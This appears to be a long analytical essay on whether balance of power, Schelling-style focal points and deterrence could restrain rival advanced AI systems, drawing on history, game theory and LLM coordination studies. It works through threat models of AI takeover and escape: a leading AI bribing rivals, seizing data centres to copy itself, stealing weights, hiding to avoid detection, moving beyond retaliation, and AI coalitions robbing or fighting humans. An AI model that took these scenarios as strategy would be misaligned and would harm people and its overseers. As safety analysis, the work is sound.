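Waltz claimed that dominance had led to a new balance throughout the centuries we know about. He and most other theorists drew mainly on modern Europe, which could not show whether the claim held elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore looked beyond modern Europe in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. A book from the same project, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies, ranging from the Assyrian empire and its neighbours (900 to 600 BCE) to East Asia (1300 to 1900 CE).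 The others cover the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and Rome, which has two.

The project tested whether power ended up divided among two or more major states, and whether states tried to prevent dominance by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. An alliance counted as balancing only if its members aimed it at the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy was bandwagoning, even if it felt much safer.

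Kaufman and colleagues report that in their cases the result "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". By hegemony they mean that one state controls the foreign policy of others, and they class a system as mainly hierarchical when one state dominates most of it. This doesn't mean that balancing always failed. An anonymous reader's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), summarise it as concluding that balancing played a role only about half the time. The figure is second-hand and vague, but it suggests that balancing is far from a universal law.

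According to Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China*, rival states balanced successfully against the kingdoms of Wei and Qi when each was rising, but not against Qin, which went on to unify the country. In one campaign, an army relieved the besieged state of Zhao by marching on Wei's capital, which forced Wei to bring its troops home. The states therefore already knew how to help each other when they failed to balance against Qin.

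Part of the explanation may be that the strongest state can act to weaken the coalition against it. Kaufman and colleagues describe how expanding powers offered some opponents rewards for staying out or changing sides, and bribed officials inside states they meant to conquer. A leading AI system could try similar methods. It might offer one rival computing time, and if companies still control their systems, it could keep another out of the fight by persuading only the company that owns it.

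The book also emphasises how much a conqueror gains from each conquest. Some empires were much better than others at turning captured land into further strength, and a balance was easier to overturn where those gains were large. In this respect, a balance among AI systems looks easier to overturn than one among ancient empires. A king had to garrison a new province and wait for its taxes, but an AI system that seized an intact data centre could be running more copies of itself there the same day.

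Two other parts of the historical account are more encouraging. European balances survived partly because new powers such as Russia and the United States entered from the edges of the system, and new AI developers might play the same role if they could still get chips. Ancient states struggled to copy stronger rivals because reform threatened powerful people at home, such as landed nobles. An AI system would not face that obstacle, although its owner might still refuse to let it change.

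It is hard to know how much weight to give such old cases. As Millidge's caveat about slow communication suggests, kingdoms that took weeks to exchange messages failed for reasons that might not affect AI systems linked by fast networks. But buck-passing and bribery can happen even when communication is fast, as when Britain and France passed the buck in the 1930s despite having telephones.

The wider literature has also moved away from confident claims about balancing. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the combined evidence. A weak version might survive, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but don't reliably form a balance in response. If the same holds for AI systems, coalitions against a leader would form fairly often, but not reliably enough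 to depend on.

### What language models recommend

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asked seven language models to choose between these strategies. It gave them 400 scenarios about international politics, 100 of them about alliances. Specialists wrote the scenarios, and the researchers filled in different pairs of countries, producing an average of about 120 versions of each alliance scenario. In one example, a rising power is challenging the dominant state, and a country in the same region must decide whether to oppose the rising power or support it in the hope of a better position later. The models had to answer with a single letter.

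Every alliance scenario offered two options, and one of them was always balancing. The alternative varied:

| Alternative to balancing | What it meant | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning | Align with the strong or rising power | 36 |
| Power maximisation | Build up aggressively and seek dominance | 33 |
| Buck-passing | Do nothing and hope that others respond | 31 |

All seven models chose balancing more than 70 percent of the time. Bandwagoning or buck-passing came second, depending on the model, and power maximisation came last for all of them. Mixtral 8x22B chose balancing 8.63 percentage points more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the differences between models on alliances were not statistically significant. In Payne's crisis games, by contrast, the models behaved very differently from one another.

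As Jensen and colleagues point out, the headline figure for balancing is high partly because the option was available every time. A model choosing at random would have picked balancing in 50 percent of cases and each alternative in roughly 17 percent. The figures for power maximisation are low partly because it appeared in only 33 of the 100 scenarios. Qwen2 72B chose it most often, at 6.67 percent of all answers, or about one time in five when it was available.

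The models were also advising countries and had nothing of their own at stake. No model had to find an ally, pay for a war or decide whether to believe a promise, and real coalitions have tended to break down over these problems. Textbooks and newspapers often recommend balancing as the prudent response to a rising power, and a model trained on them could repeat the recommendation without being inclined to act on it. The researchers ran the closed models in December 2024, and much stronger systems have since replaced all seven. A closer test of Millidge's argument would need at least three AI systems with resources of their own, and a leader free to offer one of them a share of another's resources.

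## How could AI systems settle on the same limits without an agreement?

Weaker AI systems can restrain a leader only if they resist the same acts and the leader knows which acts those are. Suppose the system with 25 percent of all capabilities would fight if the leader damaged a rival's data centre, while the system with 35 percent would fight only if the leader altered a rival's software. The leader could then do either and face a single opponent. The two weaker systems could negotiate, but rivals may not trust each other's promises, or may not want to reveal how much they would tolerate.

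The American economist Thomas Schelling studied how rivals can find shared limits without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which also shaped thinking about nuclear deterrence, he begins his explanation with a puzzle that involves no rivalry.

### Meeting without a message

Two strangers have to meet in New York City, but they can't communicate and nobody has told them where or when to go. Each wants to go wherever the other goes, and knows the other wants the same. Schelling posed this problem to people around New Haven, Connecticut. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

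Schelling called an option like the station a focal point. People choose it because each expects the others to find it obvious. He also asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, and 36 of them said heads. Two people picked at random from that group would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had flipped coins. He admitted that his samples were unscientific.

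An option often stands out because it is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave 15 people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to pick a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. What stands out also depends on who is choosing. A mathematician might go to the centre of gravity of an oddly shaped field, but that helps only if the other person is a mathematician too.

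### When the two sides want different limits

Rivals usually prefer different limits. Schelling thought they could often settle on one anyway through what he called tacit bargaining, in which they rely on their actions and expectations of each other instead of an explicit agreement.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, use the same pool of computers, and each must choose a rule for claiming them. A does better if they keep the existing shares, and B does better if the shares are equal. If they follow different rules, they fight over the computers and both end up with nothing.

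| | B follows existing shares | B follows equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| A follows existing shares | A gets 6, B gets 4 | Both get 0 |
| A follows equal shares | Both get 0 | A gets 4, B gets 6 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one more than the other. If each system chose at random, they would match half the time and average 2.5 each, less than the 4 that the worse-off system gets when they match.

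Suppose B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A will follow the existing shares, simply because everyone can already see them. B's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 if it goes along and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 if it holds out for equal shares. B does better by accepting the rule it likes less whenever it thinks the chance of A following the existing shares is above 60 percent. The focal point changes what each system expects the other to do but none of the payoffs in the table.

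Schelling ran a game with the same proportions. If both players said heads, A won $3 and B won $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Of the 22 people playing A, 16 said heads. So did 15 of the 22 people playing B, although they would have won more if both players had said tails. If everyone had held out for $3, every A would have said heads and every B tails, and nobody would have won anything.

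The detail that leads parties to the same limit may have little to do with fairness or strength. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split. In another puzzle, two commanders each had to draw the line their troops would hold, knowing that any overlap or gap would mean a battle. Most people drew it exactly along the river, while the 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

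Schelling thought the same forces operate when people can talk, because talking doesn't settle which of many acceptable deals they should take. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and plausibly stop there, but a retreat to 49 suggests more concessions are coming. Precedent and the status quo attract negotiators in a similar way.

### Why "none" holds better than "some"

The armies fighting in Europe during the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited it and they feared retaliation, but Schelling thought the simplicity of the limit mattered too. Other rules could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning, and some might have suited both sides better. But neither side had any reason to expect the other to pick the same one of these rules, whereas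 both could understand "no gas" without explanation.

Limits of degree would cause similar trouble between AI systems. Suppose A and B both tolerate a little probing of their networks, but A thinks the limit is 100 intrusions a month and B thinks it is 50. A makes 80 in good faith. B sees this as a violation and responds with 120, which A also sees as a violation. Even if they agreed on the number, B would have to estimate how many intrusions it had missed, so it might wrongly accuse A. If the limit were zero, a single confirmed intrusion would show that somebody had crossed it.

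One accident can break an all-or-nothing limit, and afterwards there may be no obvious place to stop. Schelling thought this could itself make rivals careful, and that a side might accept a limited defeat rather than break a rule it could not replace in time. He didn't claim to know how often tacit limits would succeed, and his reasoning was more useful for working out what a limit might look like if rivals found one.

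We can't assume that a limit people find obvious, such as not using nuclear weapons, will stop an AI system. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but in the crisis games that Payne ran, language models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. They started all-out strategic nuclear war far less often. The models seem to have treated tactical weapons as one more step in ordinary fighting and set their own limit at a higher level of escalation. Payne adds that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use. The games also placed every action on one scale of escalation, which may have made the nuclear threshold look like a matter of degree.

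### Limits that AI systems might recognise

Leaving another system's weights alone is probably the closest equivalent to "no gas". The limit needs no numerical threshold, because any alteration would break it, and a system that wants to keep its goals has good reason to care about alterations. It could detect them by comparing its weights with a stored copy. Theft is harder to notice, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. In either case, the victim has to work out who was responsible, since criminals may attack the same machines. It is also unclear exactly what the limit covers, because a rival can copy some of a system's skill without touching its weights, by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers.

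Damage to hardware is easier to see, but it may be less clear whose hardware it is, since several systems could rent space on the same machine. A system could also disable a rival's data centre without touching the building, by cutting off electricity to the whole region. The systems would need the same view of whether this broke the rule, and the answer isn't obvious.

AI systems could settle on the present division of computing power as a limit, since it is the status quo. But shares are a matter of degree, and they change whenever somebody opens a data centre. If three systems hold 40%, 35% and 25%, and the leader builds its way to 42%, it would break a rule that froze the shares, even though its rivals lost no computing power. A rule against taking computing power by force would be much clearer, but it could not preserve a balance by itself because the leader could still outgrow all its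 rivals peacefully.

If the systems did need a numerical cap, they would probably settle on a power of ten. When Schelling asked 41 people to try to name the same amount of money, 38 named a power of ten. The European Union's AI Act also uses one, setting the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ training operations.

Existing property law covers many more cases than any of these rules. It assigns owners to data centres, and language models learn from enough legal text that each system could expect the others to know the basics. It is less clear across borders, where a server in one country may belong to a company in a second and run a model for a customer in a third. Systems that had escaped their owners would also have to give back the computers they were running on if they followed property law strictly. They could instead treat whatever hardware a system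 occupies as its own, but rivals might not extend the law in the same way.

One system could also create a focal point by announcing a limit before anyone else did. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter, and one of them proposed R just before the referee banned further communication. Eight of the nine people who received this proposal chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. They had no way to suggest a different letter. An AI system or its developer might shape everybody's expectations in the same way, and would probably announce a limit that suited itself.

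### Could shared law protect people too?

Of these candidates, existing law matters most to people, because it already protects them. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people worry too much about how much AI systems' values might differ from their own. He would rather work on ways for people and AI systems to live in peace. One is to mix them, so that many natural alliances include both. Another is for both to keep the peace through the same institutions, or at least similar ones.

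On this view, agents can share a legal system without sharing values. Someone choosing where to retire would probably care more about whether the courts protected their savings than whether the neighbours had similar tastes. But retired people don't usually live among neighbours who could easily take everything they own, so anyone making this argument has to explain why strong AI systems would respect the property of weak humans.

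Self-interest might be enough. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems each hold 9.5 percent of all wealth, and people hold the remaining 5 percent. If the ten systems take everything people have and split it equally, each rises to 10 percent. But they have shown that a majority will rob a minority when it can, and any of them could be the next victim. If the robbery raises a system's risk of losing everything from zero to more than 5 percent, that system would have done better to leave people alone. Law would then work as a standing promise to side with whoever is attacked, and each system would have a selfish reason to keep it.

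The argument's weakness is that the line between AI systems and people could itself be a focal point. If everyone regarded people as a separate case, an AI system that helped rob them would still face almost no risk of being robbed next, so it would gain from the robbery. This is a good reason to take seriously Hanson's advice about mixing the two groups, because a coalition would find it harder to exclude people whose property and interests were not clearly separate from those of the AI systems.

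Yudkowsky's objection would still apply. Systems that had followed human law for years could write a new law that protected only themselves and switch to it all at once, provided they trusted each other to keep it. Focal points matter most to agents who find it hard to communicate and organise, and advanced AI systems might find both easy. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, similarly argues that people value law partly because they have limited memories, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limitations have less reason to value it.

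As a defender of Hanson can reply, rewriting the law seems likely to reopen every question about who owns what, and systems doing well under the old rules would probably resist. But this mainly protects the systems. They could keep all of property law as it applied to each other and remove only the parts that protected people. Hanson's proposal therefore looks much more promising while AI systems still depend on people and work inside human organisations. Relying on it after that would be risky.

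### How well language models find focal points

Much of this depends on whether AI systems find the same things obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on this. They borrowed two sets of 14 questions from an experiment that economists had run with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question listed five options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions came in three versions:

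- "Pick" asked for any option.
- "Guess" asked what a partner would choose.
- "Coordinate" rewarded both players if they chose the same option.

The main analysis covered seven open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders.

The researchers scored the answers with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). For Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails, this gives (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised score. With five options, this score is about 1 if players choose at random and 5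 if they all agree.

The averages below pool the answers of the larger models in each family. The "culture" columns come from prompting the models to answer as somebody from Amsterdam or Nottingham would.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
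| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models matched each other much more often than people did without being asked to. When told to coordinate, people improved a great deal and the models only slightly. In Nottingham, people went from 1.20 to 2.18, while Llama went from 2.21 to 2.50. This suggests that the models matched mainly because they would have given the same answers anyway, and that they adjusted to a partner much less than people did.

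When the researchers combined all seven models, people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group because their answers varied less. (Aharon and colleagues say that people still beat same-family groups on the Nottingham questions, which seems to conflict with Llama's average in the table.) In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the same options tend to stand out to copies of one model, that this happens less across different models, and that seeing others' earlier choices strengthens the effect.

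Most people trying to coordinate chose Saturday night from the list of times, while the models split between two answers. When offered several prizes, people chose "win money" and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71, often choosing chocolate, and did slightly better when told just to pick one. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which would be an excellent focal point among mathematicians.

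Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not clearly improve the GPT-oss models' results, and sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Since the order was random, a partner with a differently ordered list would probably choose something else. Longer reasoning may fail to help because a model can find more reasons for more options without learning which of them its partner will find obvious.

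The "culture" prompt helped much more, and with it the models matched or beat human scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, their score under "coordinate" rose to 4.74, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night. The prompt did not help with a question about American states, where people chose Florida. Part of the improvement probably came from extra information, because the prompt named a city and, under "guess" and "coordinate", told the models that their partner was a person from there. Schelling made a similar point that couples who lose each other in a department store can find each other easily if the management puts up a sign telling them to meet at the information booth. Developers might be able to give AI systems a focal point in much the same way.

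### From matching answers to respecting limits

The second game in the study, the Bargaining Table, is closer to a dispute over resources. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board with discs of different values scattered around it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one player or the other. The owner of a disc gets its full value if the players agree on who that is, but if they disagree, both lose 20 percent of the value, so each player loses 0.6 on a contested disc worth 3.

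Every division that both players accept is an equilibrium, even one that gives all the discs to the same player, so five discs allow 2⁵ = 32 equilibria. An obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearest player, and Aharon and colleagues compared GPT-oss with an artificial player that followed this rule. When people played each other, the two sides earned about 51 points in total. When GPT-oss played against the recorded choices of 93 university students, the total was about 61. Two players who claimed everything would have lost about 42 points between them.

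GPT-oss-120B also did much better than the smaller GPT-oss-20B, but most of the benefit went to its partner. With no special prompt, the human side averaged 32.0 points with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one, while both models averaged about 28.5. More reasoning again did not improve the results.

These experiments show that models can often find the same answer, and even divide things up, without talking. They provide much less evidence about whether a model would respect a limit when it could gain by breaking it. A player who says "tails" when everyone else says "heads" gains nothing. On the Bargaining Table, a player who claims a disc that the other side also claims immediately and automatically loses points. By contrast, an AI system that secretly copied a rival's weights might gain a lot and never be caught. A focal point can help systems identify the same limit, but something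 else has to make crossing it unattractive.

The lists also made the task easier, since real systems would have to think of the possible limits themselves. A mismatch between real systems could start a fight before they had a chance to learn from it. Newer models might do better than those in the main analysis, but reasoning did not help, so general progress may not solve the problem.

### Do people and AI systems share any focal points?

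Wars usually have limits, but in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein doubts that a war between people and AI systems would have many. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both do best if both hold back, but the risk is worth taking only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. Focal points help create that confidence.

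Goldstein worries that the usual limits rely on the two sides being similar. An army that spares enemy civilians can hope the enemy will spare its civilians in return. AI systems may have no civilians, because any of them might be able to join the fighting. They may have no cities or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people. Biological weapons, which terrify humans, might do nothing to software. In each case it is hard to say what reciprocity would mean.

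Aharon and colleagues found some indirect support for this. When they pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B under the "coordinate" prompt, the normalised score was 0.54 lower than for people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The "culture" prompt reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. People and models seem to settle on different answers, but developers may be able to narrow the gap.

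Goldstein suggests deliberately creating the missing similarities. People could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or publish a list that matched each human city to a computing cluster. They might also give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war could focus on its borders. A separate territory conflicts with Hanson's advice to mix people and AI systems. A clear border might keep a war limited once it began, but it would also mark people as a separate group that AI systems could easily agree to attack. Goldstein's other suggestion, letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, fits much better with Hanson's approach.

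The argument is considerably weaker for two AI systems. Both have weights and depend on hardware, so each can understand what the other stands to lose and can answer an attack in kind. Both have probably learned about borders, property and past wars from similar text. If they belong to the same family, they are also more likely to find the same options obvious.

Some pairs of AI systems would still be so different that they would find it hard to settle on the same limits. A promise not to steal weights does not help a system whose developer has already published them, though it may help a rival with secret weights a great deal. A system in three large data centres and one spread across a million rented machines would have similar trouble agreeing on what counted as an equal response to an attack. AI systems would also have no precedents of their own, because none have fought each other before.

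Goldstein also suggests building AI systems with many different designs, because systems that think differently would find it harder to act together against people. But these differences would also make it harder for them to settle on the same limits when fighting each other. Even if more similar systems could settle on limits, people might benefit little, since the limits that come most naturally to AI systems, such as leaving each other's weights and hardware alone, don't protect humans.

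## What would deter one AI system from attacking another?

Even if two AI systems both treat each other's weights as off limits, one might still tamper with the other's if the gain was large enough. Deterrence prevents an attack by making the expected loss greater than the expected gain. It doesn't require goodwill or a shared idea of fairness, but the potential attacker has to believe that it would actually suffer the loss.

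### The attacker's calculation

Suppose one system is thinking about disabling another's data centres. The attack has a chance *p* of working and would bring a gain *G* if it did. There is also a chance *q* that somebody identifies the attacker and retaliates, which would impose a penalty *L*. On average, the attacker comes out ahead if *pG* is greater than *qL*.

Suppose one AI system's attack on another has a 50 percent chance of working, and success is worth 20 to the attacker. The attacker also faces a 50 percent chance of retaliation, which would set it back 30. Its expected gain is 10 and its expected loss is 15, so it is better off not attacking. If it can cut the chance of retaliation to 20 percent by disguising itself, the expected loss falls to 6 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

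A defender can try to change any of the four. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when good defences make an attack unlikely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment when the defender relies on retaliation. Denial works even if nobody can identify the attacker, which could be a considerable advantage among AI systems.

A successful attack may destroy the system that would have retaliated, so the formula is wrong to treat its four quantities as separate. If punishment follows only when the attack fails, the expected loss in the first example drops from 15 to 7.5, and attacking becomes worthwhile. Deterrence by punishment therefore depends on someone being able to retaliate even after an attack succeeds.

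### Making a threat believable

For deterrence to work, whoever is able to retaliate must also be willing to. Retaliation uses up resources, may provoke another attack and doesn't restore what the victim lost. An attacker who knows this may expect the victim to do nothing.

Schelling argued that a party can make a threat credible by giving up its ability to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. An AI system might commit itself in this way by installing a program that retaliates automatically. Payne cites experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But a rival would still have to confirm that the program was running, and the program's owner could alter the machines it ran on at any time. Letting the rival inspect those machines closely enough to be sure might also show it where to strike. And if the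 program mistook a fault for an attack, it would retaliate and start a war.

A threat of war is hard to believe when the stakes are small. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, would each lose 100 in a war, and they are arguing over a computing cluster worth 10 to A and 4 to B. A would be foolish to start a war over the cluster, and B knows this. But A could take a step that carries a 5 percent risk of war. Each system's expected loss would then be 5, which is less than the cluster is worth to A and more than it is worth to B. If B expects A to go through with it, B should give way. A chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", is named after threats of this kind.

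But B can do the same to A. If they take ten such steps between them, the chance of war reaches about 40 percent, even though neither chose war.

### Fear of being struck first

A system may also attack because it is afraid. Consider two systems with these results, which differ from the earlier example only in that a system caught unready now loses everything:

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
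| A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A strikes | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both systems do best if both hold back. But if A thinks B will strike with probability *r*, holding back is worth 10(1 − *r*) to A, while striking is worth 6(1 − *r*) + 3*r*. Striking is better for A once *r* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent.

Even a threshold that high may not prevent an attack, because each side's estimate depends partly on what it thinks the other fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether these fears could compound and act as a "multiplier" on a modest initial chance of attack, even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

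A variation on the table shows how it could. Suppose systems differ in their payoff from striking an unready rival, and each knows only its own payoff. If the payoffs are spread evenly from 1 to 11, 10 percent of systems would get more than 10, so they would strike even a rival that was certain to hold back. A system with a payoff of 9.8 would leave a peaceful rival alone, but the risk that it is facing one of the 10 percent is enough to make it strike too. This slightly raises the risk of attack for every other system, so a few with lower payoffs also strike. The process settles when about 16 percent of systems would attack.

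If the figures range from 2 to 12 instead, 20 percent of systems would strike even a peaceful rival, and the process raises the share that strike to 40 percent. If the whole range moves up by another 0.1, the process continues until every system strikes, although 79 percent of them would have left a peaceful rival alone. In this example, a tiny increase in how tempting attack looks turns a tense peace into certain war, and the systems might get no warning that they were close to it.

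The best remedy is to make being struck less disastrous, because a system that can survive an attack can wait to see whether one is really coming. If a system that is caught unready still gets 2, as in the earlier example, fear alone justifies a strike only when the other side is more than 80 percent likely to strike. If it gets more than 3, holding back is better however likely an attack is.

### Copies, culprits and damage

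Nuclear powers hid missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that they could retaliate after an attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Schelling noticed that this could reverse the usual advice about disarmament, because deterrence depends on how many missiles would survive. Suppose each missile fired at another has a 50 percent chance of destroying it, and adequate retaliation takes 40 missiles. If a treaty limits each side to 20, a first strike leaves the victim with about 10, which is too few. If the limit is 200, about 100 survive, which is enough.

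Two other conditions helped. A missile's path shows where it came from, so the victim would usually know whom to punish. Tests and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what the weapons did. Scholars still argue about how much any of this explains the absence of nuclear war. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) defends game theory as a guide to conflict but argues that Schelling's explanation was wrong. It is therefore reasonable to check whether these conditions hold among AI systems, but they have not been proven to prevent attacks.

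Surviving an attack looks like the easiest requirement of deterrence for software to meet. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying any given copy of a system. With 10 copies, the chance that at least one survives is only about 10 percent. With 1,000 copies, it is almost certain that at least one survives. These figures assume that the copies survive or fail independently. If they all run on software with the same flaw, extra copies add very little protection.

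To retaliate after an attack (a "second strike"), an AI system would need more than a backup on a disk in a vault. The surviving copy would need a computer to run on, electricity and a way into its enemy's machines, whereas a submarine carries its own missiles. The system would therefore have to hide working hardware as well as its weights, and large amounts of hardware are hard to hide.

Copies also protect the attacker, because they shrink *L* in the first calculation. The victim would have to threaten something that copying doesn't replace, such as computing power, money or a half-finished project. Rivals could also threaten people to deter a system that cares about them, but that wouldn't deter a system that cares only about digits of pi. Punishment might therefore restrain well-meaning systems more than indifferent ones, which is roughly the opposite of what people would want.

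Identifying the culprit is probably the hardest condition to meet. An attacker can work through someone else's machines, copy a third system's habits so that the victim retaliates against the wrong one, or make sabotage look like a fault. Suppose a system suffers 50 serious faults and one act of sabotage a year, and it has a test that flags 95 percent of sabotage but also 5 percent of ordinary faults. In an average year, the test flags 0.95 acts of sabotage and 2.5 faults, so a system that retaliated after every flag would be wrong almost three times out of four.

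Demonstrating strength is also difficult. A state can parade a missile and still use it afterwards, but if an AI system proves that it can break into a rival's network, the rival may find the flaw and fix it. The strongest systems would therefore have good reason to keep their best methods secret, but those methods can't deter rivals who don't know about them.

Secret methods also make the defender's calculations less reliable, because it can't estimate how many copies would survive a kind of attack it has never imagined. This uncertainty might make an attacker more cautious, since the defender could have secret methods too, but it might equally make a frightened system strike before it learned what those methods were.

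### Would many superintelligences restrain one another?

Wenger hopes that AI systems would deter one another, as nuclear powers have. Wenger argues that nuclear deterrence arose only because the secrets of the atomic bomb leaked to the Soviet Union early on, so that two powers had the bomb instead of one. By analogy, a superintelligence that knew it had rivals would be much more likely to realise that they would oppose it, and might destroy it, if it attempted domination.

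Wenger also borrows an idea from the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations keep quiet so that more advanced ones won't find and destroy them. A superintelligence could "stay dark" by gathering enough resources to pursue its goals but not enough to be conspicuous. He concedes that a group of such systems might gang up on humanity, and finds it only "somewhat reassuring" that stable outcomes may exist.

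These two ideas fit together badly. Nuclear powers deter one another by making it known that they can retaliate. A hidden system can make others generally nervous, but it can't tell them what it would fight over or show that it could survive an attack. In the novels, civilisations stay silent because being seen can get them killed, a situation much closer to everybody striking first than to mutual restraint. Today's leading systems could hardly hide anyway, since they run in enormous data centres whose locations are public.

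Making attackers easier to catch is another way to deter them. Cankaya (2026), in *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma*, argues that order without a central enforcer is possible if attacking is against each actor's own interest. The essay, published on the forum LessWrong, borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography: someone who will cheat if they can get away with it but not if they are likely to be caught. The theory measures a system's protection by a deterrence factor, ε, meaning that the chance of detection is at least ε times the chance that the adversary cheats. If ε is 0.8, a cheat faces at least an 80 percent chance of detection.

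If undetected cheating brings a gain of *G* and detection brings a loss of *L*, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − ε)*G* is greater than ε*L*, where ε is the probability of detection. With the earlier figures of *G* = 20 and *L* = 30, any ε above 0.4 is enough to deter cheating, so the defender doesn't have to catch every attack.

Cankaya, drawing on the security writers Richard Bejtlich and David Bianco, argues that an intruder has to go unnoticed at every stage of an attack, because the defender needs to notice only once. This reverses what computer security people often say, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of giving the intruder away, the chance of detection is about 65 percent. Larger attacks also tend to leave more traces, so the most damaging ones may be the easiest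 to deter.

This is a good argument about human attackers, but parts of it apply poorly to AI systems. Cankaya points out that every member of a conspiracy can expose it, as Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance. A thousand copies of one model with the same goals would include no obvious whistleblower. A more capable intruder might also have a 1 percent chance of giving itself away at each step instead of 10 percent, which would cut the overall chance of detection to below 10 percent. And detecting an attack is useful only if someone can still stop it or punish the attacker.

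A more basic objection is that a superintelligence could move beyond the reach of retaliation. Deterrence assumes that the victim can survive an attack, that the attacker has something to lose, and that rivals can watch where attackers prepare. A superintelligence might move part of its assets underground or into space, build factories that build more factories, and attack only once it had a weapon its rivals had never seen. It would then have little to lose from retaliation against the assets it had left behind.

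But an escaping system would first need rockets, mines and factories, which are conspicuous in their early stages, when the system is still within reach. Rivals could stop it if they watched closely and were willing to act on evidence of preparation alone. However, they would then be attacking, perhaps by mistake, a system that hasn't attacked yet, which brings back the fear of surprise attack. Cankaya's approach therefore looks most useful for systems not far beyond human ability, which still rely on supply chains that others can see.

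### Attack and defence in late 2026

How much fear is justified depends largely on the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Much of the fighting among AI systems would probably consist of breaking into computers, and attackers have become better at this very quickly.

The best recent evidence is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute is a British government body that tests AI models, partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy is much harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy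 took five months to design, build and secure.

Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its ranges. If a copy that survived an attack could do the same for a few hundred dollars, it would not need a hidden data centre to retaliate.

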